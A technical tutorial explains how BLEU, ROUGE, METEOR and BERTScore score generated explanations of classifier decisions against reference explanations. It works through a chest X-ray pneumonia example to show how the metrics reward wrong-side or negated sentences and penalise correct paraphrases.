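# Evaluating natural-language explanations of classifier decisions with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

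## What is an explanation of a classifier's decision compared with?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one or more labels from a fixed list. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or label a chest X-ray with one or more lung conditions. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they have learned in millions or billions of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why one X-ray was labelled as pneumonia and another was not. Some researchers therefore pair the classifier with a model that writes an explanation, usually a sentence or two of free text giving reasons for the label.

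The usual automatic test compares a generated explanation, the candidate, with a reference explanation that a person has written for the same input. A formula measures how close the two texts are. The best-known formulas are BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and runs of words that two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares words through numerical vectors from a language model. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026), a study of chest X-ray explanations, notes that most work in the field relies on such comparisons alone to measure how sensible its explanations are.

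### What an explanation adds to a label

*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) presents a system whose classifier labels each of ten findings negative, uncertain or positive. A doctor who sees "pneumonia: positive" doesn't learn which sign in the image supports it, or where that sign is. Saliency maps, the more common aid in medical imaging, colour the regions that most affected the output. Kayser and colleagues object that these maps show how much a region affects the output but not why. A sentence can name the sign, give its location in the lung and connect it to the disease, as radiologists do in their reports.

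There are two common ways to produce the explanation. In one, called predict-then-explain, the classifier runs first. A separate text generator then receives the image features, all the classifier's predictions and the name of the diagnosis to explain. Kayser and colleagues' generator writes one explanation for each diagnosis that the classifier has marked uncertain or positive. Developers can attach a generator to a finished classifier without changing it, or they can train the two together, so that training also adjusts the classifier to reduce errors in the explanations.

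The alternative is a single model that writes both the label and the explanation. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to do this in *WT5?!* by putting the word "explain" in front of its input. For a film review that complained about the acting, the target output was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible", where the first word is the label.

Some systems generate the explanation first and compute the label from it. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared this with predicting the label first, on a task about pairs of sentences. Explaining first lowered label accuracy from about 84% to just under 82%, but in the best version it raised the share of correct explanations from about 35% to 64%, by the researchers' own grading of a small sample. Part of that gain came from a better generator, since a simpler explain-first model reached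 only about 50%.

### Where reference explanations come from

*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) describes a review of 65 datasets that sorts people's explanations for labels into highlighted words, free text and structured explanations. Of these, free text is the form that needs scores like BLEU, because two people can give the same reason in different words.

Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, are the cheapest source of reference explanations. Camburu and colleagues used them to add explanations to an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the second describes a man touching a truck. The label is entailment, and the worker wrote, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies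 that he is touching it." Workers first highlighted the words that mattered for the label, then had to use at least half of them in their explanation. Software rejected explanations that were very short or that copied either sentence.

Even so, when the researchers graded 1,000 of these explanations, they found an error rate of 9.6% overall and almost 20% for the entailment pairs, where workers often gave only part of the argument. Other collections are worse. In CoS-E, a set of explanations for common-sense questions, Narang and colleagues found a question whose answer was "cooties" and whose reference explanation was "american horror comedy film directed", so a good candidate explanation would score badly against it.

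In medicine, crowd workers lack the knowledge to write explanations, and specialists' time is expensive. Kayser and colleagues instead built their dataset, MIMIC-NLE, by automatically extracting some 38,000 explanatory sentences from radiologists' existing reports. These sentences have the vocabulary and habits of real clinical prose, but the radiologists wrote them for other doctors, without a classifier in mind.

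A third source is experts who write out their reasoning on request. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had ten medical experts do so for 500 difficult questions. Two physicians annotated each question independently and a third settled disagreements. One question concerns a man who develops a fever and a cough a week after entering hospital with a stroke, and asks which microbe is the likeliest cause. The reference has three steps:

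- The blood results and temperature suggest a bacterial infection.
- A new fever, cough and X-ray change after a week in hospital point to hospital-acquired pneumonia.
- In a patient like this one, the most common culprit is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

A reference in this form allows partial credit. A model that named the wrong microbe still got two of the three steps right.

Language models have begun to draft references too. For *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), a set of questions and answers about chest X-rays, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a paragraph of clinical reasoning for each item and radiologists verified it. Zhou and colleagues distrust model-written references because they may introduce incorrect knowledge or flawed reasoning into the standard. How much a radiologist's check reduces that risk depends on how closely the radiologist reads, and a fluent draft is easy to approve without close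 reading.

Whoever writes it, a reference explanation normally justifies the label that the dataset counts as correct. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), the review of explanation datasets by Sarah Wiegreffe and Ana Marasović, describes the texts it covers as explanations of human decisions. So when a classifier gets a case wrong, its explanation usually has no suitable reference. Kayser and colleagues handled this by scoring only the explanations of correctly predicted labels, which leaves out the cases where a doctor might most want to know what went wrong.

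### Why researchers use a formula instead of a reader

The practice of comparing a system's output with reference texts comes from machine translation. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to see the effect of daily changes. The evaluators' work also couldn't be reused, because a judgement of last month's translations doesn't apply to this month's. Developers pay for a set of references once and can use it to test every later version of a system.

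Zhou and colleagues recently measured the difference in speed. Running five text-comparison scores on their medical explanations took 9 minutes on average. A large language model that graded the same material against the experts' steps took 311 minutes, and human experts took 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours.

Repeatability is another advantage of these metrics. With the same settings, a formula gives the same two texts the same score in any laboratory. Human raters differ in severity, and Papineni and colleagues had to correct for judges who were more generous than others. A repeatable score can still be wrong, but it takes so little effort to compute that researchers can recalculate it after every change to a model.

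### The arithmetic behind the scores

Before comparing two texts, a program has to split them into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, "Unreal!" may split into "Un", "real" and "!" (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*).

Precision and recall measure how much two sets of tokens overlap. For example, if each word is one token, the reference "fluid fills the left lung" and the candidate "fluid in the lung" share three tokens: "fluid", "the" and "lung".

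- Precision is the share of the candidate that matches: 3 of 4 words, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate recovers: 3 of 5 words, or 0.60.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.67.

A one-word candidate, "fluid", would have perfect precision and a recall of only 0.20. A very long candidate can have high recall and poor precision. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, which is why researchers often report it.

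Researchers judge whether an automatic score is useful by checking whether it rises and falls with people's ratings. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no such relation) to 1 (both rise together). The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The Spearman correlation first replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only whether the two orders match. Suppose four explanations have human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and automatic scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Spearman is 1 because the orders are identical, but Pearson is 0.90 because the large jump to the last score takes the points off a straight line. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, gives an example with a perfectly consistent order and a Pearson correlation of 0.78. Pearson is also sensitive to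 one or two odd values, so a high or low figure from a small sample may be misleading.

The ratings are themselves uncertain, because people disagree. Inter-rater agreement measures how far independent raters give the same rating, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. But one calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on both "abnormal" and "normal" often enough to reach:

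0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52

Cohen's kappa, the most familiar of the corrected measures, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, corrects for chance in a similar way and also adjusts for small samples.

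### A pneumonia example

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and a radiologist has written the reference explanation. Three systems each produce a candidate explanation.

- Reference: "Right lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia"
- Candidate A: "Airspace opacity at the right lung base suggests pneumonia"
- Candidate B: "Left lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia"
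- Candidate C: "Right lower lobe consolidation is not consistent with pneumonia"

The lower lobe is the lowest of the large divisions of a lung, and the lung base is the bottom of the lung, just above the diaphragm. "Right" means the patient's right. An opacity is an area that looks denser than normal lung on the image. The Common Vein's teaching page *Opacity in the Lungs* describes consolidation as one kind of opacity, in which something other than air fills the airspaces. Airspaces are the parts of the lung that hold air and exchange gas. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier et al., 2024) notes that radiologists use the term "airspace opacity" when material has built up there.

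Candidate A is therefore a close paraphrase. "Opacity" is broader than "consolidation" and "base" is less precise than "lower lobe", but it reports much the same sign in the same place and draws the same conclusion. Its wording is also ordinary. Kayser and colleagues counted "suggest" 19,787 times and "consistent with" 14,654 times in the radiology reports they searched. Candidate B puts the disease in the wrong lung, and Candidate C negates the diagnosis it should support. A doctor would accept A and reject the other two, although B differs from the reference by one word and C by one added word.

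### What closeness to the reference is supposed to show

Papineni and colleagues based BLEU on the explicit assumption that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. Their method allows for several references because they did not expect a single correct wording. They wanted scores to match human judgement on average over many sentences, not on each one.

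The assumption holds less well for explanations than for translations. Camburu and colleagues had three people explain each of their test pairs, then used BLEU to score the third person's text against the other two. The score was 22.5, where identical texts would get 100. People given the same sentences and the same label chose very different words.

A translator and a translation program work from the same original sentence, so a reference translation is evidence of what the program should have produced. The person who writes a reference explanation, however, has seen the X-ray but not the workings of the classifier. Closeness to the reference might therefore show that an explanation describes the X-ray correctly or that it describes how the classifier reached its decision, but not necessarily both.

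One question is whether the text describes the image correctly and gives a doctor a sensible reason for the label. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people. This is close but not identical, since candidate B would convince anyone who had not seen the X-ray. The other question is whether the reasons in the text are the ones that led the classifier to the label, which the paper calls "faithfulness". If the classifier had reached "pneumonia" from something other than the consolidation, a system could return the radiologist's sentence word for word and still give a false account of the decision.

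## What do BLEU and ROUGE count?

BLEU and ROUGE count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate explanation shares with its reference. One-word runs are called unigrams, two-word runs bigrams, and three-word runs trigrams. Neither metric accounts for meaning, so "opacity" matches "consolidation" no better than it matches "banana". The main difference is that BLEU is based on precision and ROUGE, in its original form, on recall.

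BLEU and ROUGE were both created for tasks other than evaluating explanations. Papineni and colleagues made BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", for machine translation. In 2004, Lin applied similar counts to automatic summaries in *ROUGE*, short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation". In both names, "understudy" means a stand-in for a human judge.

### How BLEU works

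Plain precision has a loophole, because a system can repeat a common word. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate translation that consists of the word "the" seven times. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of the candidate occurs in it, and precision is a perfect 7/7. BLEU closes the loophole by clipping the count: a word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the candidate gets 2/7. The same rule applies to longer runs:

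pₙ = shared n-grams, after clipping ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

BLEU normally uses four of these precisions, p₁ to p₄. Shared single words suggest that the candidate has the right content, and longer shared runs suggest that it is fluent. Precision falls steeply as the runs get longer, so p₁ would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU therefore uses the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions.

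Very short candidates need separate treatment. The candidate "of the" can have perfect precision against a long reference that happens to contain those two words. BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If a system shortens the radiologist's sentence from the pneumonia example to "consolidation is consistent with pneumonia", all of its n-grams occur in the reference, so each precision is 1. But the candidate has five words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 8/5), or 0.549. Since each precision is 1, the BLEU score is also 0.549. Long candidates don't need a similar penalty because every extra word already lowers precision.

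Papineni and colleagues rejected recall, the seemingly more natural remedy for missing words, because they wanted to use several references at once. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate that contains the most reference words is "I always invariably perpetually do", which is worse than any of the three.

### BLEU for the three candidates

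In lower case and without punctuation, the reference is "right lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia". It has 8 unigrams, 7 bigrams, 6 trigrams and 5 runs of four words. The candidates are:

- A: "airspace opacity at the right lung base suggests pneumonia"
- B: "left lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia"
- C: "right lower lobe consolidation is not consistent with pneumonia"

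| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Shared unigrams | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| Shared bigrams | 0 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
| Shared trigrams | 0 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Shared 4-grams | 0 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.597 |

Candidate A shares "right" and "pneumonia" with the reference, but no two neighbouring words. Its score is (2/9 × 0 × 0 × 0)^(1/4), which is 0.

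In candidate B, only the runs that begin with "left" fail to match, one of each length. The product of its precisions is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.5, and the fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841.

In candidate C, "not" is the only unmatched word, but because it is in the middle of the sentence, it belongs to two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, none of which occur in the reference. The product of the four n-gram precisions is 8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6 = 0.127, and its fourth root is 0.597.

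The score therefore depends heavily on where a wrong word falls. Candidate B's wrong word is the first in the sentence, and B scores 0.841. If B had kept "right" and changed "lower" to "upper", it would still have had one wrong word out of eight, but it would have scored 0.707, only because a wrong second word interrupts more runs than a wrong first word.

### Single sentences and whole test sets

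Candidate A scores zero because BLEU multiplies the precisions for each n-gram length. If a candidate shares no n-gram of one of those lengths with the reference, that precision is zero, and so is the product, however high the other precisions are. An explanation of three words or fewer has no 4-grams to count.

Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean is harsh in this way, but they expected the problem to be extremely rare because they didn't intend BLEU for single sentences. Standard BLEU counts the shared n-grams over a whole test set and divides by the total number of n-grams in the candidates. It also adds up the lengths before computing the brevity penalty, so terse and wordy sentences can offset each other.

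If the three candidates formed a test set, each with the same reference, the pooled precisions would be 17/26, 12/23, 9/20 and 6/17, giving a corpus-level BLEU of 0.482. That figure doesn't show that one of the three explanations scored zero on its own.

BLEU's inventors rely on this pooling to defend it. In their example, a system writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia", and BLEU penalises it heavily on the longer runs of words. They expected such penalties to affect all systems equally over hundreds of sentences and translators of different styles, and so to cancel out when researchers compare systems. This argument doesn't support using BLEU to judge a single explanation. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warn that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless because of the zeros.

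Researchers who want sentence scores anyway use smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number. There are several ways to do it, and they give very different results for a short text:

- Exponential smoothing replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and the next with 1/8. Candidate A's precisions become 2/9, 1/16, 1/28 and 1/48, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.057.
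- Add-one smoothing adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction above the unigrams. Candidate A then has 2/9, 1/9, 1/8 and 1/7, and scores 0.145.

Add-one smoothing also raises B to 0.860 and C to 0.656, although neither had an n-gram precision of zero. Average sentence-level BLEU over short explanations may therefore depend heavily on the smoothing method, particularly if many candidates are paraphrases like A.

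### How ROUGE works

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-N is the simplest, with N standing for the length of the run, so that ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. Lin defined it as recall:

ROUGE-N = shared n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

Lin tested the ROUGE scores on summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations that limited summary length. Recall suited this setting because systems couldn't raise it by writing more. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) describes a later version of the software that also reports precision and F1, for texts without a fixed length. F1 is the safer choice for explanations, since they usually have no fixed length.

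ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order. The words don't have to be neighbours. If LCS is the number of words in that list, then:

- recall = LCS ÷ number of words in the reference
- precision = LCS ÷ number of words in the candidate
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × recall × precision ÷ (recall + β² × precision)

The constant β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1, the last formula is the ordinary F1. The summarisation conferences used a β so large that only recall counted.

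Lin shows the effect of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is "police the gunman" for the first candidate and "the gunman" for the second, so their scores are 3/4 and 2/4. Lin concludes that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences, although a pair of four-word sentences is weak evidence for that. ROUGE-L can also miss correct fragments when they are in the wrong order. "The gunman police killed" contains both "the gunman" and "police killed", but ROUGE-L counts only one of them and gives the sentence 2/4, the same score as "the gunman kill police".

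Lin's package also contains ROUGE-W, which gives extra credit when the words of the common subsequence are adjacent, and ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words in the same order with any gap between them. ROUGE-L has a separate version for texts of several sentences, which compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and collects all the words that match in at least one comparison. A two-sentence explanation can therefore get different scores depending on whether the software treats it as two sentences or one long string.

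### ROUGE for the three candidates

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 2/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 2/9 | 7/8 | 8/9 |
| **ROUGE-1 F1** | 0.235 | 0.875 | 0.941 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| ROUGE-2 precision | 0/8 | 6/7 | 6/8 |
| **ROUGE-2 F1** | 0 | 0.857 | 0.800 |
| Longest common subsequence | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 2/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 2/9 | 7/8 | 8/9 |
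| **ROUGE-L F1** | 0.235 | 0.875 | 0.941 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L agree here because the shared words appear in the same order in all the texts. For candidate A the common subsequence is "right pneumonia". For B it is everything after "left", and for C it is the whole reference.

Candidate C contains every word of the reference in the right order, plus one extra word. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are a perfect 1.00 when calculated as recall alone, the form in which Lin introduced them. The extra word lowers the F1 scores by only 0.06. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit et al., 2019) lists among the limitations of both BLEU and ROUGE that a few added negations can reverse a text's meaning and leave its score high.

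The two wrong explanations, B and C, rank differently depending on the metric. C scores higher than B on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but lower on ROUGE-2 and BLEU, because those two count runs of consecutive words, which "not" interrupts. A scores far below both on every metric, although it is the only one of the three that a doctor would accept.

### More than one reference

A second reference gives a paraphrase another chance to match. BLEU accepts an n-gram if it occurs in any of the references, clips its count at the highest number in any single one, and takes r from the reference whose length is closest to the candidate's. The same candidate therefore scores higher with more references. Papineni and colleagues scored one human translator at 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. Camburu and colleagues reported a score of 22.5 (0.225 on this scale) for people's explanations using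 two references, so it isn't comparable with a model's score against one.

Suppose a second radiologist describes the same X-ray as "right lung base opacity, likely pneumonia". Candidate A shares the words "opacity", "right", "lung", "base" and "pneumonia" with this description, so its precision is 5/9 and its recall is 5/6. ROUGE-1 therefore rises from 0.235 to 0.667. ROUGE-L rises less, to 0.533, because "opacity" comes before "right lung base" in the candidate and after it in the reference. BLEU also counts more matches: 5 of 9 unigrams, 2 of 8 bigrams and 1 of 7 trigrams. But unsmoothed BLEU-4 is still 0 because the two descriptions share no run of four words.

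With several references, researchers using ROUGE have to choose between the average score and the best match, which here would be 0.451 and 0.667. In notes from 2005, Lin recommends the average for summaries, and the best match for translations and for answers that define a term, where matching one good text is enough. Explanations seem closer to translations and definitions, since a doctor needs one sound reason, not a blend of everyone's wording.

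Reiter and Belz observed in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009) that BLEU-like scores work best with several references by different authors. Writing these can take a lot of expert time. For a system they had experience with, which summarised data about newborn babies in intensive care, an experienced clinician could need several hours to write one reference, and a hundred could take two to three months. A one-sentence explanation takes far less time, but it still needs a specialist. In translation, Papineni and colleagues found that their five systems kept the same order when they picked one of four references at random for each document. They concluded that one reference may be enough if the test set is large and the references don't all come from the same translator.

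### What changes with one-sentence explanations

Most one-sentence explanations are much shorter than the texts used to validate BLEU and ROUGE. Papineni and colleagues drew their conclusions from about 500 sentences at a time, and many of Lin's summaries ran to 100 words or more. McKinney and colleagues point out that overlap scores are often inadequate for the long outputs of current language models. Single sentences are a problem too, because they contain so few words to count. In an eight-word reference, each word contributes an eighth of ROUGE-1 recall, so "is" counts as much as "right".

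Stock phrases therefore account for much of the score. Suppose a system writes "pleural effusion is consistent with pneumonia". Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, is a different sign from the one the radiologist named, but the sentence shares "is consistent with pneumonia" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.571, more than twice that of candidate A.

For very short summaries of about 10 words, Lin found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L followed human judgements of content much more closely than ROUGE-2 or the scores for longer word sequences did. This is a reason, though not a strong one, to prefer ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L for one-sentence explanations. Lin compared the average scores of whole systems, and the judges marked how much of a reference summary each text covered, not whether its reasoning was sound.

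### METEOR

METEOR is a translation score that Banerjee and Lavie designed to correct several faults they saw in BLEU, including its lack of recall. It pairs up individual words in stages. The software first pairs identical words. It then pairs words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and finally synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of general English. Each word can have only one partner. If there are several ways to pair the same number of words, METEOR picks the one that disturbs the word order least. From the pairs it computes precision P and recall R, and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

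Fmean = 10 × P × R ÷ (R + 9 × P)

A fragmentation penalty then accounts for word order. The software groups the paired words into chunks, where a chunk is a run of words that are neighbours in both texts:

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ paired words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

Banerjee and Lavie illustrate chunks with the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match words in the reference, and the matches form two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". P is 1, R is 6/7 and the penalty is only 0.019, so the score is 0.853.

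For the pneumonia example, the same formula gives 0.123 for candidate A, 0.874 for B and 0.980 for C. The synonym stage doesn't help A, because an opacity and a consolidation are related findings, not synonyms. The emphasis on recall helps C, which contains the whole reference. METEOR can reward a paraphrase that BLEU misses, but only if a general thesaurus lists the paraphrase's words as synonyms of the words in the reference.

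### How settings change a score

The same two texts can get different scores from different software, or from the same software with different options. For example, the scores above exclude punctuation, but many programs treat the final full stop as a token. The reference and the candidates all end with one, so each candidate gains a match. This raises candidate B's BLEU from 0.841 to 0.863 and candidate C's from 0.597 to 0.658.

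Hyphens can lower the scores more. Suppose a system reproduces the radiologist's sentence exactly, except that it writes "lower-lobe" with a hyphen. If the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, separates hyphenated words, BLEU and ROUGE-1 are both 1. If it keeps "lower-lobe" as one token, ROUGE-1 drops to 0.80 and BLEU drops to 0.558, which is below the BLEU score of candidate C, even though C denies the diagnosis.

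Capital letters matter too. The reference originally began with "Right", while candidate A has "right" in mid-sentence. A case-sensitive program doesn't match them, so A's unigram precision falls from 2/9 to 1/9.

Stemming reduces words to a common stem before the comparison. In Lin's example, it would turn "killed" into "kill", so "police kill the gunman" would match its reference perfectly. The original ROUGE software leaves stemming off by default.

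ROUGE users can also remove stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "with". Lin found that this usually brought the scores closer to human judgements of summaries. It is risky for clinical explanations because many stopword lists include "not". Without that word, candidate C is identical to the reference and scores a perfect 1.

Even a correct description of the options may not be enough, because software changes between versions. Lin's 2005 notes report a bug in earlier releases of ROUGE 1.5 that left the last item of every test set out of the average. *Meteor* (Lavie and Agarwal, 2007) describes a METEOR release with new parameters, so its scores may not be comparable with those from the 2005 formula.

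### SacreBLEU and what a paper should report

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) tested how much such choices matter by scoring the same output from one machine translation system with several common ways of preparing the text. For German to English, BLEU was 31.2 on a scale of 0 to 100 with one widely used tokeniser, and 33.0 with the official scoring script of the field's main annual competition. Ignoring capital letters raised the latter score to 34.2. Many papers claim progress based on smaller differences than these.

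Post also tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, but couldn't tell for four of them. He attributes most of the trouble to researchers tokenising the references themselves before running the scoring program, so that each laboratory compares its output with a slightly different set of references. This mistake shifted scores by half a point in an early version of his own software.

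His remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that takes unprocessed text and does the tokenisation itself. For standard translation tests it also downloads the references, so users never handle them. It prints each score with a line recording the treatment of capitals, the number of references, the smoothing method, the test set, the tokeniser and the program's version. The program now also computes two other translation scores, chrF and TER, according to its *sacreBLEU* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

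SacreBLEU solves only part of the problem for explanations, because researchers still have to supply the reference explanations themselves, and should supply them unprocessed. Medical papers also differ in which BLEU scores they report. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 14 studies of systems that write radiology reports. One gives BLEU-2, which stops at bigrams, another gives BLEU-4, and several give everything from BLEU-1 to BLEU-4. A figure labelled only "BLEU" is therefore hard to interpret, since Candidate C would score 0.889 on BLEU-1, 0.816 on BLEU-2 and 0.597 on BLEU-4.

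To make a score reproducible, a paper on explanations needs to state:

- **For every score:** the software and its version, the tokeniser, the treatment of capitals and punctuation, and the number of references for each explanation.
- **For BLEU:** the longest n-gram, the smoothing method, and whether the figure is a corpus-level score or an average of sentence scores.
- **For ROUGE:** the variant, whether the figure is recall, precision or F1, any stemming or removal of stopwords, the rule for combining several references, and for ROUGE-L the treatment of explanations with more than one sentence.
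- **For METEOR:** the parameters and the kinds of word match, since synonyms depend on an outside database.

Researchers also have to report which explanations they scored. Post notes that a popular English–German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and that many researchers don't say which they used. In explanation research, Kayser and colleagues scored only the explanations of correctly predicted labels, so their figures aren't comparable with figures computed on every explanation, even with the same program and settings.

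## What does BERTScore measure?

BERTScore uses a language model to measure how closely the words of two texts match in meaning and use. Like the word-overlap scores, it reports precision, recall and F1, but it scores words by their degree of similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. For example, "opacity" can receive partial credit for matching "consolidation".

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second is a paraphrase.

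### From words to vectors

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens. BERT, the language model it uses, breaks words outside its vocabulary into smaller pieces, so "pneumothorax" might become "pneu", "mo" and "thorax". Each piece counts as a separate token in the averages that follow. A rare medical term can therefore weigh three or four times as much as "left" or "not", only because it isn't in the vocabulary.

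The model then assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. This vector is called a contextual embedding because it depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "base" gets a different vector in "lung base" than in "military base".

BERT learned its vectors by predicting hidden words in text, and words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. This helps with paraphrases, since "opacity" and "consolidation" fit many of the same gaps. But "left" and "right" both fit the gap in "consolidation in the ___ lower lobe", so their vectors tend to be similar too.

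The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (x · y) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. BERTScore scales all vectors to length 1 beforehand, so their cosine similarity is simply x · y.

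### Matching the words

The program calculates the similarity of every reference token to every candidate token. It then matches them greedily: each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a partner. If the reference has the vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, and the candidate has y₁, y₂ and so on, then:

R = (1 ÷ number of reference tokens) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

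P = (1 ÷ number of candidate tokens) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

To compute recall R, BERTScore matches each token in the reference to the most similar token in the candidate, then averages these similarities. For precision P, it matches each candidate token to the reference instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R.

The table below applies this to four words of the radiologist's reference (rows) and five words of candidate A (columns). **The similarities are invented for illustration.**

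| | airspace | opacity | right | base | pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.40 | 0.42 | **0.95** | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| lobe | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | **0.78** | 0.48 |
| consolidation | 0.66 | **0.84** | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| pneumonia | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.93** |

The highest number in each row, in bold, gives the recall:

R = (0.95 + 0.78 + 0.84 + 0.93) ÷ 4 = 0.875

The highest number in each column gives the precision:

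P = (0.66 + 0.84 + 0.95 + 0.78 + 0.93) ÷ 5 = 0.832

F1 is then 0.853. If only identical words counted, F1 for the same nine words would be 0.444, because "right" and "pneumonia" would be the only matches. Even these two words have similarities below 1 in the table, because a word's vector varies slightly with the sentence it is in.

"Airspace" and "opacity" both have "consolidation" as their best match. BERTScore allows this because it has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping rule, which would prevent two candidate words from matching the same reference word. MoverScore, another metric, finds the best pairing across the whole sentence instead of matching each word separately. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways of matching under the same conditions, whole-sentence pairing brought no consistent improvement.

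Precision and recall are also useful separately. Zhang and colleagues tested them on a set of shortened texts that people had rated. Recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the ratings for preserved meaning, while precision had 0.36. Precision correlated better than recall with the ratings for grammar. They recommend F1 for general use because it performed reliably across settings.

### Extra weight for rare words

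By default every token counts equally, as in BLEU and ROUGE. Users can switch on weights based on inverse document frequency (idf), which is higher for words that occur in fewer of the test set's reference texts:

idf(w) = −log (share of reference texts that contain w)

Recall then becomes the average of each reference token's best similarity, weighted by the token's idf. Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens.

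Suppose a test set has 100 reference explanations. "Right" and "pneumonia" each occur in 50 of them, "lobe" in 40 and "consolidation" in 10. Ignoring a small correction for unseen words, their weights are 0.69, 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30. "Consolidation" has half of the total weight, so recall in the example falls from 0.875 to 0.858, closer to that word's own score of 0.84.

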